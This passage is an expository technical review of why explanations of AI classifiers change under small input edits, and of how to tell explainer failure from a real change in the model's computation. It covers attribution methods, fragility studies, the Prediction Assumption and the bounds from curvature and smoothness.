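# Unstable explanations of AI models: telling explainer failure from a real change in the model's reasoning

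## The question and the terms it needs

An explanation of an AI model's output is unstable when a small change to the input alters the explanation but not the output. Such a change, called an input edit, may replace a word with a synonym, paraphrase the text or add slight noise. The method that produced the explanation may have failed, or the model may have computed the same output in a different way, in which case the explanation should change. The two cases look alike, but the first calls for repairing the method and the second for examining the model more closely.

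Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, gave the phrase "a sometimes tedious film" to a sentiment classifier, a model that labels text as positive or negative. The classifier labelled it Negative with a confidence of 0.98. With "exasperating" in place of "tedious", the label was still Negative, at 0.97, but the scores that an explanation method gave to the individual words changed. Suppose, for illustration, that "tedious" had the highest score in the original phrase and "film" had the highest in the edited one. The classifier may have relied on the adjective both times, while the method scored the words in the edited phrase wrongly. Or "exasperating" may carry little weight with this classifier, so that it relied instead on a learned association between "film" and bad reviews. The new explanation would then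 be correct, even though it looks less sensible than the old one. A third possibility is that the method involves random sampling, in which case a second run on the original phrase might also have given "film" the highest score.

### How the main explainers work

An explainer is any procedure that explains a model's output. Many explainers produce an attribution, which is a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The definition of a contribution varies between explainers.

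The simplest measure is the gradient, the rate at which the output would move if one input moved slightly. It is cheap to compute, but it can miss a contribution entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason that the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information (a black image, say, or a zero vector for each word). It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

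$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here F is the model, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and x receives a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change in output. The scores always add up to the output at x minus the output at x′.

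Leave-one-out scores a word without calculus, by erasing it, running the model again and recording the change. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. A word can score below zero if the model does better without it, as their classifier did without "revelatory" in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". The method fails when two words in a review would each suffice for the verdict, because erasing either one changes nothing and both score zero.

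*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a classifier's answer on one input by fitting a simple model to its answers on altered copies of that input. To explain the verdict on a review, LIME makes many copies of the review, removes a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a linear model to the answers, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Each word has one coefficient in this model, and only a limited number of coefficients can be nonzero. Those coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only local fidelity, meaning that the linear model should behave like the classifier near this input but may be badly wrong elsewhere.

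Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. Start with an empty review, add the words one at a time in some order, and note how much the output moves when a given word arrives. The word's Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who built the SHAP method on this idea, give the classic formula as a weighted average over subsets:

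$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

In this formula, F is the set of all the words and f(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. A review of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so practical versions estimate the sum from a sample of them. These versions also need a convention for what to put in place of an absent word, because most models cannot accept an input with gaps.

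Attributions link inputs to outputs but leave out what happens in between, which circuits are meant to describe. A neural network is a graph of components and connections, and a circuit is a subset of that graph that reproduces most of the network's behaviour on a task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) puts the usual size of a circuit at no more than 5% of the model. A circuit-discovery method scores the connections and keeps the most important ones.

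An example from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows how researchers grade a circuit. The task is verb agreement, and the measure is the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs. In the full model, this measure rises when "The books on the table" becomes "The book on the table". The experimenter then holds every connection outside the circuit at its value on the plural version and lets only the circuit respond to the singular one. This is a use of activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input. The grade is the rise with the circuit alone divided by the rise in the full model, and 1 is the best value. Papers on circuits call this ratio faithfulness, a narrower sense of the word than the general one below.

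A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models towards self-consistency, describes the process as two random draws, in which the model samples the reasoning from the prompt and then samples the answer from both the prompt and the reasoning. Because the second draw also uses the prompt, the answer does not have to depend on the reasoning text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore distinguishes two paths from prompt to answer, one that goes through the reasoning and one that bypasses it.

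Chains of thought are also unusual explainers because they can be part of what they explain. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites an argument by Levy and colleagues that the text is best considered an "externalized computational state", closer to scratch paper than to a report. If that is right, a change in the text may itself be a change in the computation.

### Faithfulness, and the four possible cases

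An explanation is faithful when it reflects what the model computed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In the film review, an explanation that highlights "film" is implausible, but it is faithful if the classifier relied on that word. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. A judge who sees one alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may take it for the model's actual grounds. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so a method may be faithful enough for one task, or one group of similar inputs, but not for another.

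Whether the explanation changed is one question and whether the computation changed is another, which leaves four cases.

| | The computation did not change | The computation changed |
|---|---|---|
| **The explanation did not change** | Correct report of no change | Miss |
| **The explanation changed** | False alarm | Correct report of a change |

False alarms and misses are both explainer failures. Misses are easy to overlook because the explanation stays the same. An explainer that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly stable but would miss every change in the classifier's reasoning. The table also doesn't show how an explanation changed. If the classifier shifted its reliance from "tedious" to "film" while the explainer moved its top score to "sometimes", the case would fall in the bottom right cell even though the explainer had failed.

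Anyone can find the row by comparing two explanations. Finding the column is much harder, because the natural tool for finding out what a model computed is an explainer, and the explainer is what is in doubt. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem when looking for an experimental test of attribution methods. Almost every test they could think of failed to distinguish between a faulty method, a faulty model and artefacts of altering the data, so they turned to axioms.

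### The levels at which a computation can change

The column headings are also ambiguous. Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's reasoning process is and how two such processes could be compared, and they find no standard definition. In the strictest sense, almost any edit changes the model's reasoning, because it alters some numbers inside the network. A genuine change therefore means a difference in the model's computation between the original and the edited input, at a stated level of description. Four levels matter: the output label, the output probabilities, the function's behaviour around the input (how the output would respond to further edits), and the internal mechanism.

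After two more substitutions in the film review, the phrase reads "a occasionally exasperating flick". The label is still Negative, but the model's confidence in it has dropped from 0.98 to 0.57. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that when two inputs get the same label, this is only weak evidence that the model processed them the same way.

A function can also return the same output at two nearby inputs but respond differently to small changes around each. For example, min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of two numbers. At (1, 1.1) it returns 1, and slightly changing x₁ changes the output, while slightly changing x₂ does not. At (1.1, 1) it also returns 1, but now the output responds to slight changes in x₂ and not in x₁.

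A model's internal mechanism can change between two inputs even when its behaviour does not. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical input-output behaviour may implement radically different computations, and the same could happen between two inputs to one model. For example, a network could contain two copies of the same sentiment calculation, one active when a review contains "film" and the other when it contains "flick". Swapping the words would leave the label, the probabilities and the response to further edits unchanged, but different components would perform the calculation.

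Conversely, a model's label can change without a change in its mechanism. For example, a classifier might add up fixed word weights and output Negative when the sum is below a threshold. An edit that moves the sum across the threshold changes the label, but the classifier still applies the same rule.

An explainer can therefore detect changes only at the levels it is sensitive to. Gradients and integrated gradients depend only on the function the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues make this a requirement called implementation invariance, under which two networks with equal outputs on all inputs should receive identical attributions. Neither method could detect the switch between the duplicate calculations, although a circuit could reveal it. It would be unfair to count that as a miss unless someone had offered the attribution as an account of the mechanism.

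Wu and colleagues point out that a circuit may match the full model's output on one sample but compute a vastly different function elsewhere. Agreement over the whole relevant region of inputs is better evidence, but they consider even that a crude surrogate for having found the algorithm the model uses. They know of no unified framework for measuring agreement between algorithms directly.

### Where a changed explanation can come from

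*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) traces unstable explanations to the explainer, to the model, and sometimes to the user, whose sense of which inputs are similar may differ from the model's. Four possible causes matter for telling explainer failure from a real change in the model's reasoning.

Re-run noise is the variation that random sampling causes between explanations of the same input by the same explainer. LIME has it because it relies on randomly altered copies of the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this uncertainty, among others. Sampled Shapley values also have re-run noise, as do chains of thought when the model chooses its words at random. Plain gradients and integrated gradients with a fixed baseline do not have it if the model itself runs without randomness. The noise is easy to measure by running the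 explainer several times on the unedited input. A difference between the explanations of the original and edited inputs means little unless it exceeds this noise.

Repeating an explanation does not remove the explainer's systematic error. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation for LIME to find. More samples would then only estimate the wrong answer more precisely. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe that an explanation's stability depends to some extent on the curvature of the model's function, but that explanations can also change faster than the function does. The explainer causes this extra change.

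The third possible cause of an unstable explanation is a real change in the model's behaviour. Bove and colleagues describe how a model's local behaviour can vary abruptly because the task is complex or the model lacks robustness. A faithful explanation must then vary too.

The last possibility is that two explainers measure different things, which becomes a problem when someone uses one to check the other. In the min(x₁, x₂) example, with zero as the baseline for both inputs, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ at (1, 1.1) and all of it to x₂ at (1.1, 1). Shapley values give each input half the credit at both points. Neither the reversal nor the unchanged split is an error. Integrated gradients credit the input that limits the output, whereas Shapley values share the credit between two inputs that are both necessary. Leave-one-out, with zero for an erased input, gives each input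 a score of about 1, since the output falls to zero without either. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss the first two methods on this function, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. The same problem can arise within a single method when two people use different baselines.

Several of these sources can act at once. If replacing "tedious" with "exasperating" changes a LIME explanation, the change may combine sampling noise, error from the linear fit and a real shift in the classifier. One pair of explanations is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

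## Studies that found unstable explanations, and what they assumed

Much of the early evidence on unstable explanations comes from experiments in which researchers edit an input slightly, check that the model's prediction stays the same, and measure how much the explanation changes. Between 2017 and 2021, three such studies found large changes in explanations of image, text and tabular data models. The experiments did not test whether the model's reasoning also stayed the same, but many readers assumed it did and blamed the explainers.

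### The early fragility studies

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, worked with image classifiers. They call an explanation fragile if someone can make a second image that looks the same to a person and gets the same label, but has a substantially different explanation. They searched for such images by solving

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and an unchanged label}$$

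where x is the image, δ is the change to it, I is the explanation, D measures the difference between two explanations, and ε limits the change to any single pixel. In one case the classifier labelled a picture "trailer truck" before and after the edit, while the highest scores moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

Even random noise greatly changed which pixels scored highest. On 512 images, Ghorbani and colleagues changed every pixel by a fixed small amount, up or down at random. With a change of ε = 8, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. This held for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores backwards through the network. Random noise changed the overall shape of the score maps much less than the search did.

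Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned stability into a number:

$$\hat L(x_i)=\max_{\|x_i-x_j\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_j)\|_2}{\|x_i-x_j\|_2}$$

Here f is the explainer, so f(x) is a list of attribution scores. The formula gives the largest change in the explanation, per unit of change in the input, within a distance ε of the original input. It does not include the model's output, so a high value could come from a bad explainer or from a model that behaves differently at nearby points. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier and unstable ones of a small neural network. In the most striking example, an image classifier gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 before the photograph was edited and 0.7307 afterward, but the gradient-based explanations looked very different.

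Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. They say this depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a model probably wants to see every pixel that influenced the output, including background noise that matters for one image but not for the next. Someone studying the phenomenon behind the data may want an explanation that is more stable than the model, though this reason for valuing stability has little to do with faithfulness.

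Sinha and colleagues applied the design to text. Their program, ExplainFooler, takes the words of a sentence in order of importance and tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each. It discards any candidate that changes the label or changes the meaning too much, and keeps the one whose explanation differs most from the original. They compared explanations by rank correlation, which is 1 when two explanations put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Changing fewer than 10% of the words lowered the correlation by more than 20%.

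Their control, in which the program picked a candidate at random instead of the worst one, shows how much of this came from the search. For integrated gradients on DistilBERT, a small language model used to classify film reviews, the correlation was 0.65 with the worst candidate and 0.80 with a random one. So 0.20 of the total fall of 0.35 from a perfect correlation of 1 occurred without any selection for a changed explanation. The figures for LIME were almost the same, although re-run noise may account for part of its fall.

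### The inference, premise by premise

The argument from these results to a faulty explainer runs as follows:

1. The original and the edited input are similar.
2. The model makes the same prediction on both.
3. When a model makes the same prediction on similar inputs, it reasons about them in the same way.
4. If the reasoning is the same, a faithful explainer gives similar explanations.
5. The explainer gave very different explanations.
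6. Therefore, the explainer was unfaithful on at least one of the inputs.

An experimenter can check whether the inputs, the predictions and the explanations are similar. The claim about what a faithful explainer would do nearly follows from the definition of faithfulness. The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption that if the model makes the same prediction, it used the same reasoning.

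Jacovi and Goldberg found that a family of tests relies on what they named the Prediction Assumption, which holds that on similar inputs, a model "makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar". Under this assumption, an explainer is unfaithful if it explains similar inputs and outputs differently. They present the assumption as a description of how researchers were already working and leave whether it is true to later work. They also consider it unproductive to keep refuting explainers by counterexample, because no explanation captures the model completely and a determined search will always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the model.

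Not all of the early studies concluded that the explainer had failed. Ghorbani and colleagues write that a gradient method is "doing what it is supposed to do" on both the original and the edited input. They attribute the difference between the explanations to the network, whose curvature lets the gradient change direction quickly. Sinha and colleagues test three models of differing robustness to find out whether the model or the explainer causes the fragility. Explanations were fragile for all three, but this does not settle the question, because all three models may have changed their reasoning.

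RoBERTa, a more robust language model, kept an average confidence of 0.98 on the film reviews through four word substitutions, yet its explanations changed about as much as DistilBERT's when few words changed. A drop in confidence therefore cannot be the general cause of unstable explanations. The model's response to further edits, or its internal mechanism, could still have changed.

*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) challenges another premise, that the inputs are similar. It argues that images which look alike to people, or are numerically close, are not necessarily alike according to what the model has learned. It proposes a new definition of similar inputs and uses a generative network to produce them.

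### Ju and colleagues' objection

Ju and colleagues argue that a model can make the same prediction on two inputs without reasoning the same way about both. They use "Logic Trap 3" for the mistake of blaming the attribution method when the model's reasoning may really have changed. They point out that a label reduces a complicated calculation to one of a few classes. In a two-class task, even a model that reasoned at random would keep its label half the time. Tiny edits can also make a model change its label with high confidence, which suggests that a model can process inputs very differently even when they look alike to people. There is no reason to expect this to happen only when the label changes.

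To demonstrate the point, they built a two-part model whose reasoning they could observe without an explainer. A selector picks some of the words in the text, and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone. The selector passes on only the words, rather than its internal values, which could have carried information about the rest of the text. If the selected words change, the classifier is using different evidence.

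The selector picked 20% of the words for SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and 40% for MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Selecting more words did not improve performance. The model was 85.6% accurate on SST-2 and about 66% accurate on MNLI.

Ju and colleagues then adapted TextFooler, a program that swaps words for synonyms to change a model's label. Their version kept the label the same and searched for edits that minimized the overlap between the selected words. They measured overlap with the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two selections. They counted a synonym as the same word as the original, so the substitutions themselves did not lower the score.

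| Data | F1 with 10% of words edited | F1 with 20% of words edited | Expected F1 of two random selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.32 | 0.18 | about 0.20 |
| MNLI, same text types as in training | 0.43 | 0.37 | about 0.40 |
| MNLI, other text types | 0.52 | 0.43 | about 0.40 |

The last column is a simple calculation, not part of their experiment. If two unrelated selections each contain 20% of the words, on average 20% of one will also be in the other. The search therefore reduced the overlap to roughly chance when it edited a fifth of the words. On SST-2, 31.8% of sentences had an edited version that shared no selected words with the original when the program could edit 10% of the words, and 50.5% did when it could edit 20%. The label was the same in every case.

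### How much the experiment proves

These edits are the most damaging that a search could find, so the percentages are weak evidence about the effect of ordinary synonyms or paraphrases. Ju and colleagues give no figures for random edits, which would have helped. But they are arguing against a general rule, so counterexamples are enough. The comparison is fair to the studies they criticise, because ExplainFooler and the image attacks searched for damaging edits too.

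More seriously, models of this type may be unusually unstable. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, attacked five such models on five datasets by inserting short strings of words. In one beer review, inserting "yet coincidentally first as given" left the prediction correct but made the selection obviously wrong. For one model, the selection shifted towards punctuation and other meaningless tokens in 57.0% of the affected beer reviews. Part of this instability comes from training the selector and classifier together, because the classifier can adapt to poor selections early in training and the selector then learns to keep making them. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) found that the robustness of these models also varies considerably with the wording of an inserted attack and is quite sensitive to its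 position.

The selector also either keeps a word or drops it, so a slight change in how it weighs words can swap one selected word for another. An ordinary classifier might only give the second word a little more weight. In a ten-word review the selector picks about two words, so two such swaps are enough to remove all overlap. The rates from SST-2 may therefore be much higher than they would be for an ordinary classifier.

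Redundant words can also change an explanation when the classifier's rule stays the same. Suppose a review calls a film "tedious, clumsy and dull", and the selector picks "tedious" in the original and "dull" in the edited version. The classifier may well apply the same rule to both, that a harsh adjective means a negative review. Ju and colleagues treat similar selections as necessary but not sufficient for similar reasoning. If "reasoning" means the rule, this example shows that they are not necessary either. For an attribution, "reasoning" has a narrower meaning, which is how much each word contributed. At that level the evidence did change, and an attribution that gave both versions the same scores would be wrong about the classifier.

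The selected words are also an incomplete record of what influenced the output. The selector reads the whole text, so a word that never reaches the classifier can still affect the output by changing which other words the selector picks. The selected words reliably show what the classifier received, but not why the selector chose them.

Even with these reservations, the objection refutes the Prediction Assumption as a general rule, because a model can give two very similar inputs the same label but base it on different words in each. The experiment does not show how often ordinary classifiers do this under ordinary edits.

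### The proposed remedies

Ju and colleagues suggest improving stability tests by making the model's reasoning more likely to stay the same, so that a changed explanation is stronger evidence of explainer failure. One way is to test explainers on more robust models, such as those given adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading inputs. They also suggest leaving out low-confidence predictions, where they expect the model's reasoning to be more random.

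Adversarial training mainly teaches a model to keep its label, a constraint that Ju and colleagues consider too weak. The results so far are discouraging. In Sinha and colleagues' study, the adversarially trained model had less stable explanations than the other two models, with a correlation of 0.53 for integrated gradients when fewer than 10% of the words changed. The three models also differ in other ways, so this result is only suggestive. Zhang, Kong and colleagues made a closer comparison by training one select-then-classify model with and without adversarial examples. Adversarial training did not significantly improve the stability of the selected words, and in one setting the attack did more damage to the adversarially trained version.

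Dropping uncertain cases would help with some examples, such as "a occasionally exasperating flick", which the classifier labelled with little confidence. But most of the change in that explanation came with the first substitution, which replaced "tedious" with "exasperating" and hardly affected the confidence. Sinha and colleagues track the average position of the attribution scores along the sentence, which moved by 0.82 of a word after one substitution and by 0.95 after three. A confidence threshold would therefore keep the version with one substitution, which is the case that most needs explaining.

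Both remedies also run into the problem they were meant to solve, because checking whether a robust or confident model reasons the same way about two inputs requires finding out how it reasons. *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (2022) takes a different approach, leaving the input alone and disturbing the model's output instead.

### The same inference in later work

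The practice continued after this objection. Ju and colleagues presented their paper at a conference in May 2022, but in October the same six researchers published a ranking of explainers based on the test they had criticised. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, replaced words without changing the label and called an explainer unstable if its scores changed. They do not discuss the possibility that the model's reasoning had changed.

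Yang and colleagues found LIME the most stable of their five explainers, followed by integrated gradients and leave-one-out, with two simpler gradient methods last. They conclude that methods that alter the input and observe the output are more stable than gradient methods. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had found the opposite, mostly on images and tabular data. Such rankings seem to depend heavily on the data and the edits. Yang and colleagues also had people rate how similar the edited texts were to the originals, on a scale from 1 to 3. For one model on SST-2, the ratings fell from about 2.7 with one word replaced to between 2.1 and 2.2 with three, so the assumption that the inputs are similar also becomes weaker as more words are replaced.

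*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) defends the link between stability and faithfulness, arguing that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones. It grants that the result may depend on how one measures faithfulness.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent study, *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. They compared BERT and RoBERTa, two older and smaller text classifiers, with four large language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took 200 texts from each of three datasets and edited each text in 18 ways, which gave 64,800 cases across the six models. The explainer was leave-one-out, and they counted a flip whenever the most important word changed. Because an explanation might change only because the label did, they also counted flips among the cases where the label stayed the same. Among those cases, the flip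 rate was 47.1% for BERT, 12.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 7.5% for the largest model. They conclude that the instability is "a fundamental property of the attribution surface".

This control rules out a changed label as the cause, but that was already unlikely for the two older models. BERT kept its label in 99.2% of cases, and excluding the rest lowers its flip rate only from 47.5% to 47.1%. RoBERTa kept its label in every case, so the control excludes nothing. This is a little suspicious, since some edits deleted a fifth of the words. A poorly trained classifier that gave every text the same label would also never change its label, and its leave-one-out scores might be mostly noise. The paper gives no accuracy figures to help check for this.

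The control does not hold fixed the model's probabilities, its response to further edits, or its internal mechanism. For leave-one-out, the conclusion about the attributions is hard to defend. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran the models without random sampling wherever possible, so the drops in confidence that the method records should be correct. If the top word changes, the model's responses to losing a word have changed at least enough to reorder them. This can happen when two words are nearly tied, in which case the change means little. But the five highest-scoring words changed as well. Their average Jaccard index, the number of shared words divided by the number of words in either set, was about 0.6 for the two older models and 0.85 or more for the others. Later in the same paper, they describe a model with a steady label and shifting explanations as "highly unstable in its reasoning",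 which attributes the instability to the model.

The flip rate also depended heavily on the kind of edit. In the two older models, synonyms and paraphrases flipped the top word only about 3% of the time, while deleting words flipped it 83% of the time and shuffling them 69%. The overall average implies a rate of about 60% for typos. Deleting the top word forces a flip, and a typo in it may deprive the classifier of its best evidence. The count may also include false flips, because the paper's formula compares the top word's position. If the code follows the formula, deleting an earlier word could register as a flip even when the top word stays the same.

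A low flip rate also does not prove that a model's reasoning is stable. If a large model is so confident that removing any one word makes no measurable difference, all the words tie. The study's rule for ties picks the leftmost word, so it could pick the same position before and after the edit. The explanation would then look stable because leave-one-out had found no difference between the words. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues name extreme confidence as a possible source of false stability, but comparing only cases with the same label cannot rule this out. They acknowledge that a stable explanation can be consistently misleading, and that their comparison mixes the effects of model type and size.

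## When a correct explanation has to change: the mathematics

Nobody knows in advance whether an input edit changed a trained network's reasoning. With a one-line function, anyone can work out what changed and what a correct explanation should be. For some of these functions, a faithful explainer's scores must change abruptly even though the output stays exactly the same.

### The larger of two numbers

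Let f(a, b) = max(a, b), the larger of two numbers, with a baseline of zero for both inputs. An edit changes the input from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00). The output is 1.00 both times.

| Explainer | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Leave-one-out | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) |
| Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

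At the first point, a slight increase in a raises the output by the same amount, while a slight increase in b has no effect. At the second point the reverse is true, so the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). To find the Shapley values at the first point, we add the inputs in each order. Adding a first raises the output from 0 to 1.00, and adding it second raises the output only from 0.99 to 1.00. The average of these increases, 1.00 and 0.01, is 0.505. The same calculation for b gives 0.495.

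The edit is about 0.014 long. The gradient moves by 1.41, 100 times as far as the edit, while the Shapley values move by exactly the length of the edit. The gradient therefore looks 100 times worse on the stability measure of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, and this gap grows without limit as the two points get closer to the line a = b.

As with min(x₁, x₂) earlier, neither explainer is wrong. The effect of a slight change to one input did reverse, and the Shapley values split the credit almost evenly at both points because either number alone would have produced nearly all of the output. Which explainers count as unstable also depends on how a study compares their scores. All four change their top-scoring input, so all four are unstable if the study counts such flips. If it measures the distance between scores instead, only the gradient and integrated gradients are.

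A computation can change at four levels. Here, the output label and probabilities stayed the same, but the function's behaviour around the input changed. Whether the mechanism, the remaining level, also changed depends on how the network implements the function. One way is b + ReLU(a − b), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In this implementation, ReLU outputs 0.01 at the first point and zero at the second.

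### Curvature

A gradient is a list of slopes, and each slope is itself a function of the input. For a small edit δ, the change in each slope is roughly its own rate of change times the edit. Collecting these rates in a matrix H gives

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta,\qquad H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

where S is the model's score for the predicted class. The change in the score itself is roughly ∇S · δ, which depends on the slopes and not on H. An edit can therefore leave the output almost alone and still change the gradient. For example, the function x₁x₂ has the gradient (x₂, x₁). Moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) changes the output only from 1 to 0.99, but the gradient goes from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.1). An unstable gradient of this kind is a correct report of the function's curvature.

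Ghorbani and colleagues use this relation to explain why their attacks work. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradient cannot be unstable. The simplest vulnerable model applies a curve to a weighted sum, g(w · x). An edit δ changes each of its scores by a relative amount of (w · δ)g″/g′. If the edit moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, then w · δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of inputs. This helps explain why tiny changes to many thousands of pixels can add up to a large effect. However, every score in this model changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. An edit can reorder the scores only if it changes the gradient's direction as well as its length.

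The formula fails for max(a, b). This function is linear on each side of the line a = b, so H is zero at both points and the formula predicts no change. The function bends only on the line itself. ReLU networks are similar, with many linear pieces that meet at kinks.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, get around this by replacing ReLU with softplus, a rounded version whose sharpness is set by a number β. They searched for small edits that gave an image a chosen explanation while keeping the network's output nearly constant. In one case, they gave a picture of a dog the explanation of a picture of a cat. They did this for six explainers, with 100 images each, and checked the results on the original ReLU network. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. So even matching all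 the class probabilities, not just the label, does not guarantee that the explanation should stay the same.

Their theorem concerns the set of inputs that share one output value, which is like a contour line on a map. The gradient is always perpendicular to the contour, so it can turn quickly only where the contour bends sharply:

$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta C\,d(p,p_0)$$

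Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, d is the distance between two points along the contour, λ_max is the largest curvature nearby, and C depends on the network's weights. The theorem requires the nearby part of the contour to be connected and the gradient not to come too close to zero. For max(a, b), the contour at 1.00 is a square corner at (1, 1). The two inputs lie on different sides of the corner, so their gradients are at right angles.

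This is an upper limit, so sharp curvature allows a large change in the gradient but does not guarantee one. The limit also depends on distance along the contour, which can be much longer than the straight line between two inputs that look alike. Dombrowski and colleagues prove the limit only for the gradient and rely on experiments for the other five explainers.

### How a model's smoothness limits its explanations

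The averaging in integrated gradients smooths out some fluctuations, but not a kink like the one in max(a, b). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that on functions with ReLU or max components, there may be no limit to how fast the scores can change relative to the edit. If the model's gradient changes gradually, the score for input i can change by at most M + |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|L/2 per unit of edit, where M is the steepest slope, L is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes and x′ is the baseline. The factor of one half appears because the baseline stays fixed, so points on the path move half as far as the input on average.

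Explainers that compare outputs, such as Shapley values and leave-one-out, need a weaker condition. For them, it is enough that the output changes gradually, even if the slopes jump. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove this in a probabilistic form. They call an explainer astute to the extent that nearby inputs from the data get explanations no more than λ times as far apart as the inputs themselves. Suppose the model's output changes by at most L times the distance between nearby inputs, with probability at least 1 − α. Then leave-one-out stays within

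$$\lambda = 2\,d^{1/p}\,L$$

with at least the same probability, where d is the number of inputs and p is the type of distance (2 for ordinary distance). Each score is a difference between two outputs. Each output can move by L times the edit, which accounts for the 2, and combining d scores into one distance accounts for the rest. Shapley values have the same limit, because each one is an average of such differences. Their guarantee can be slightly less probable, since the model must also be smooth on inputs with several features removed.

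For max(a, b), L is 1 and there are two inputs, so λ is about 2.8. The Shapley values have a ratio of 1, well below this bound. The gradient's ratio of 100 does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover gradients.

Khan and colleagues also trained the same four-layer network with a strong constraint on L, a weak one and none, and found that stronger constraints made the explanations more stable. Since a smooth model guarantees stable scores, exactly computed scores that exceed the limit must come from a model that is less smooth than assumed. Sampled Shapley values could also exceed the limit because they vary between runs. The limit is also loose (with 1,000 inputs, λ is about 63 times L), so an explainer could make large errors without exceeding it.

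The paper also describes a clear case of explainer failure. LIME has an option for tabular data that sorts each feature into bins before explaining a prediction. If one bin ends at age 40, applicants aged 39.9 and 40.1 can get completely different explanations, even if the model's output changes smoothly with age.

### Explanations that tell people how to change an outcome

People who have been refused a loan may care less about how the model works than about what they could do to get a different answer. Such an option is called recourse. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that explanations meant to provide recourse cannot always be stable.

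Suppose a person with features x can move a distance of at most δ and is satisfied if the benefit of moving to y reaches a threshold τ. An attribution φ is recourse sensitive if, wherever a satisfactory move exists, it points towards one:

$$\varphi_f(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some } \alpha>0 \text{ and some satisfactory, reachable } y$$

The requirement is lenient. The attribution can point in any satisfactory direction and have any length, and where no move would help, it can be anything.

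The theorem has four main conditions:

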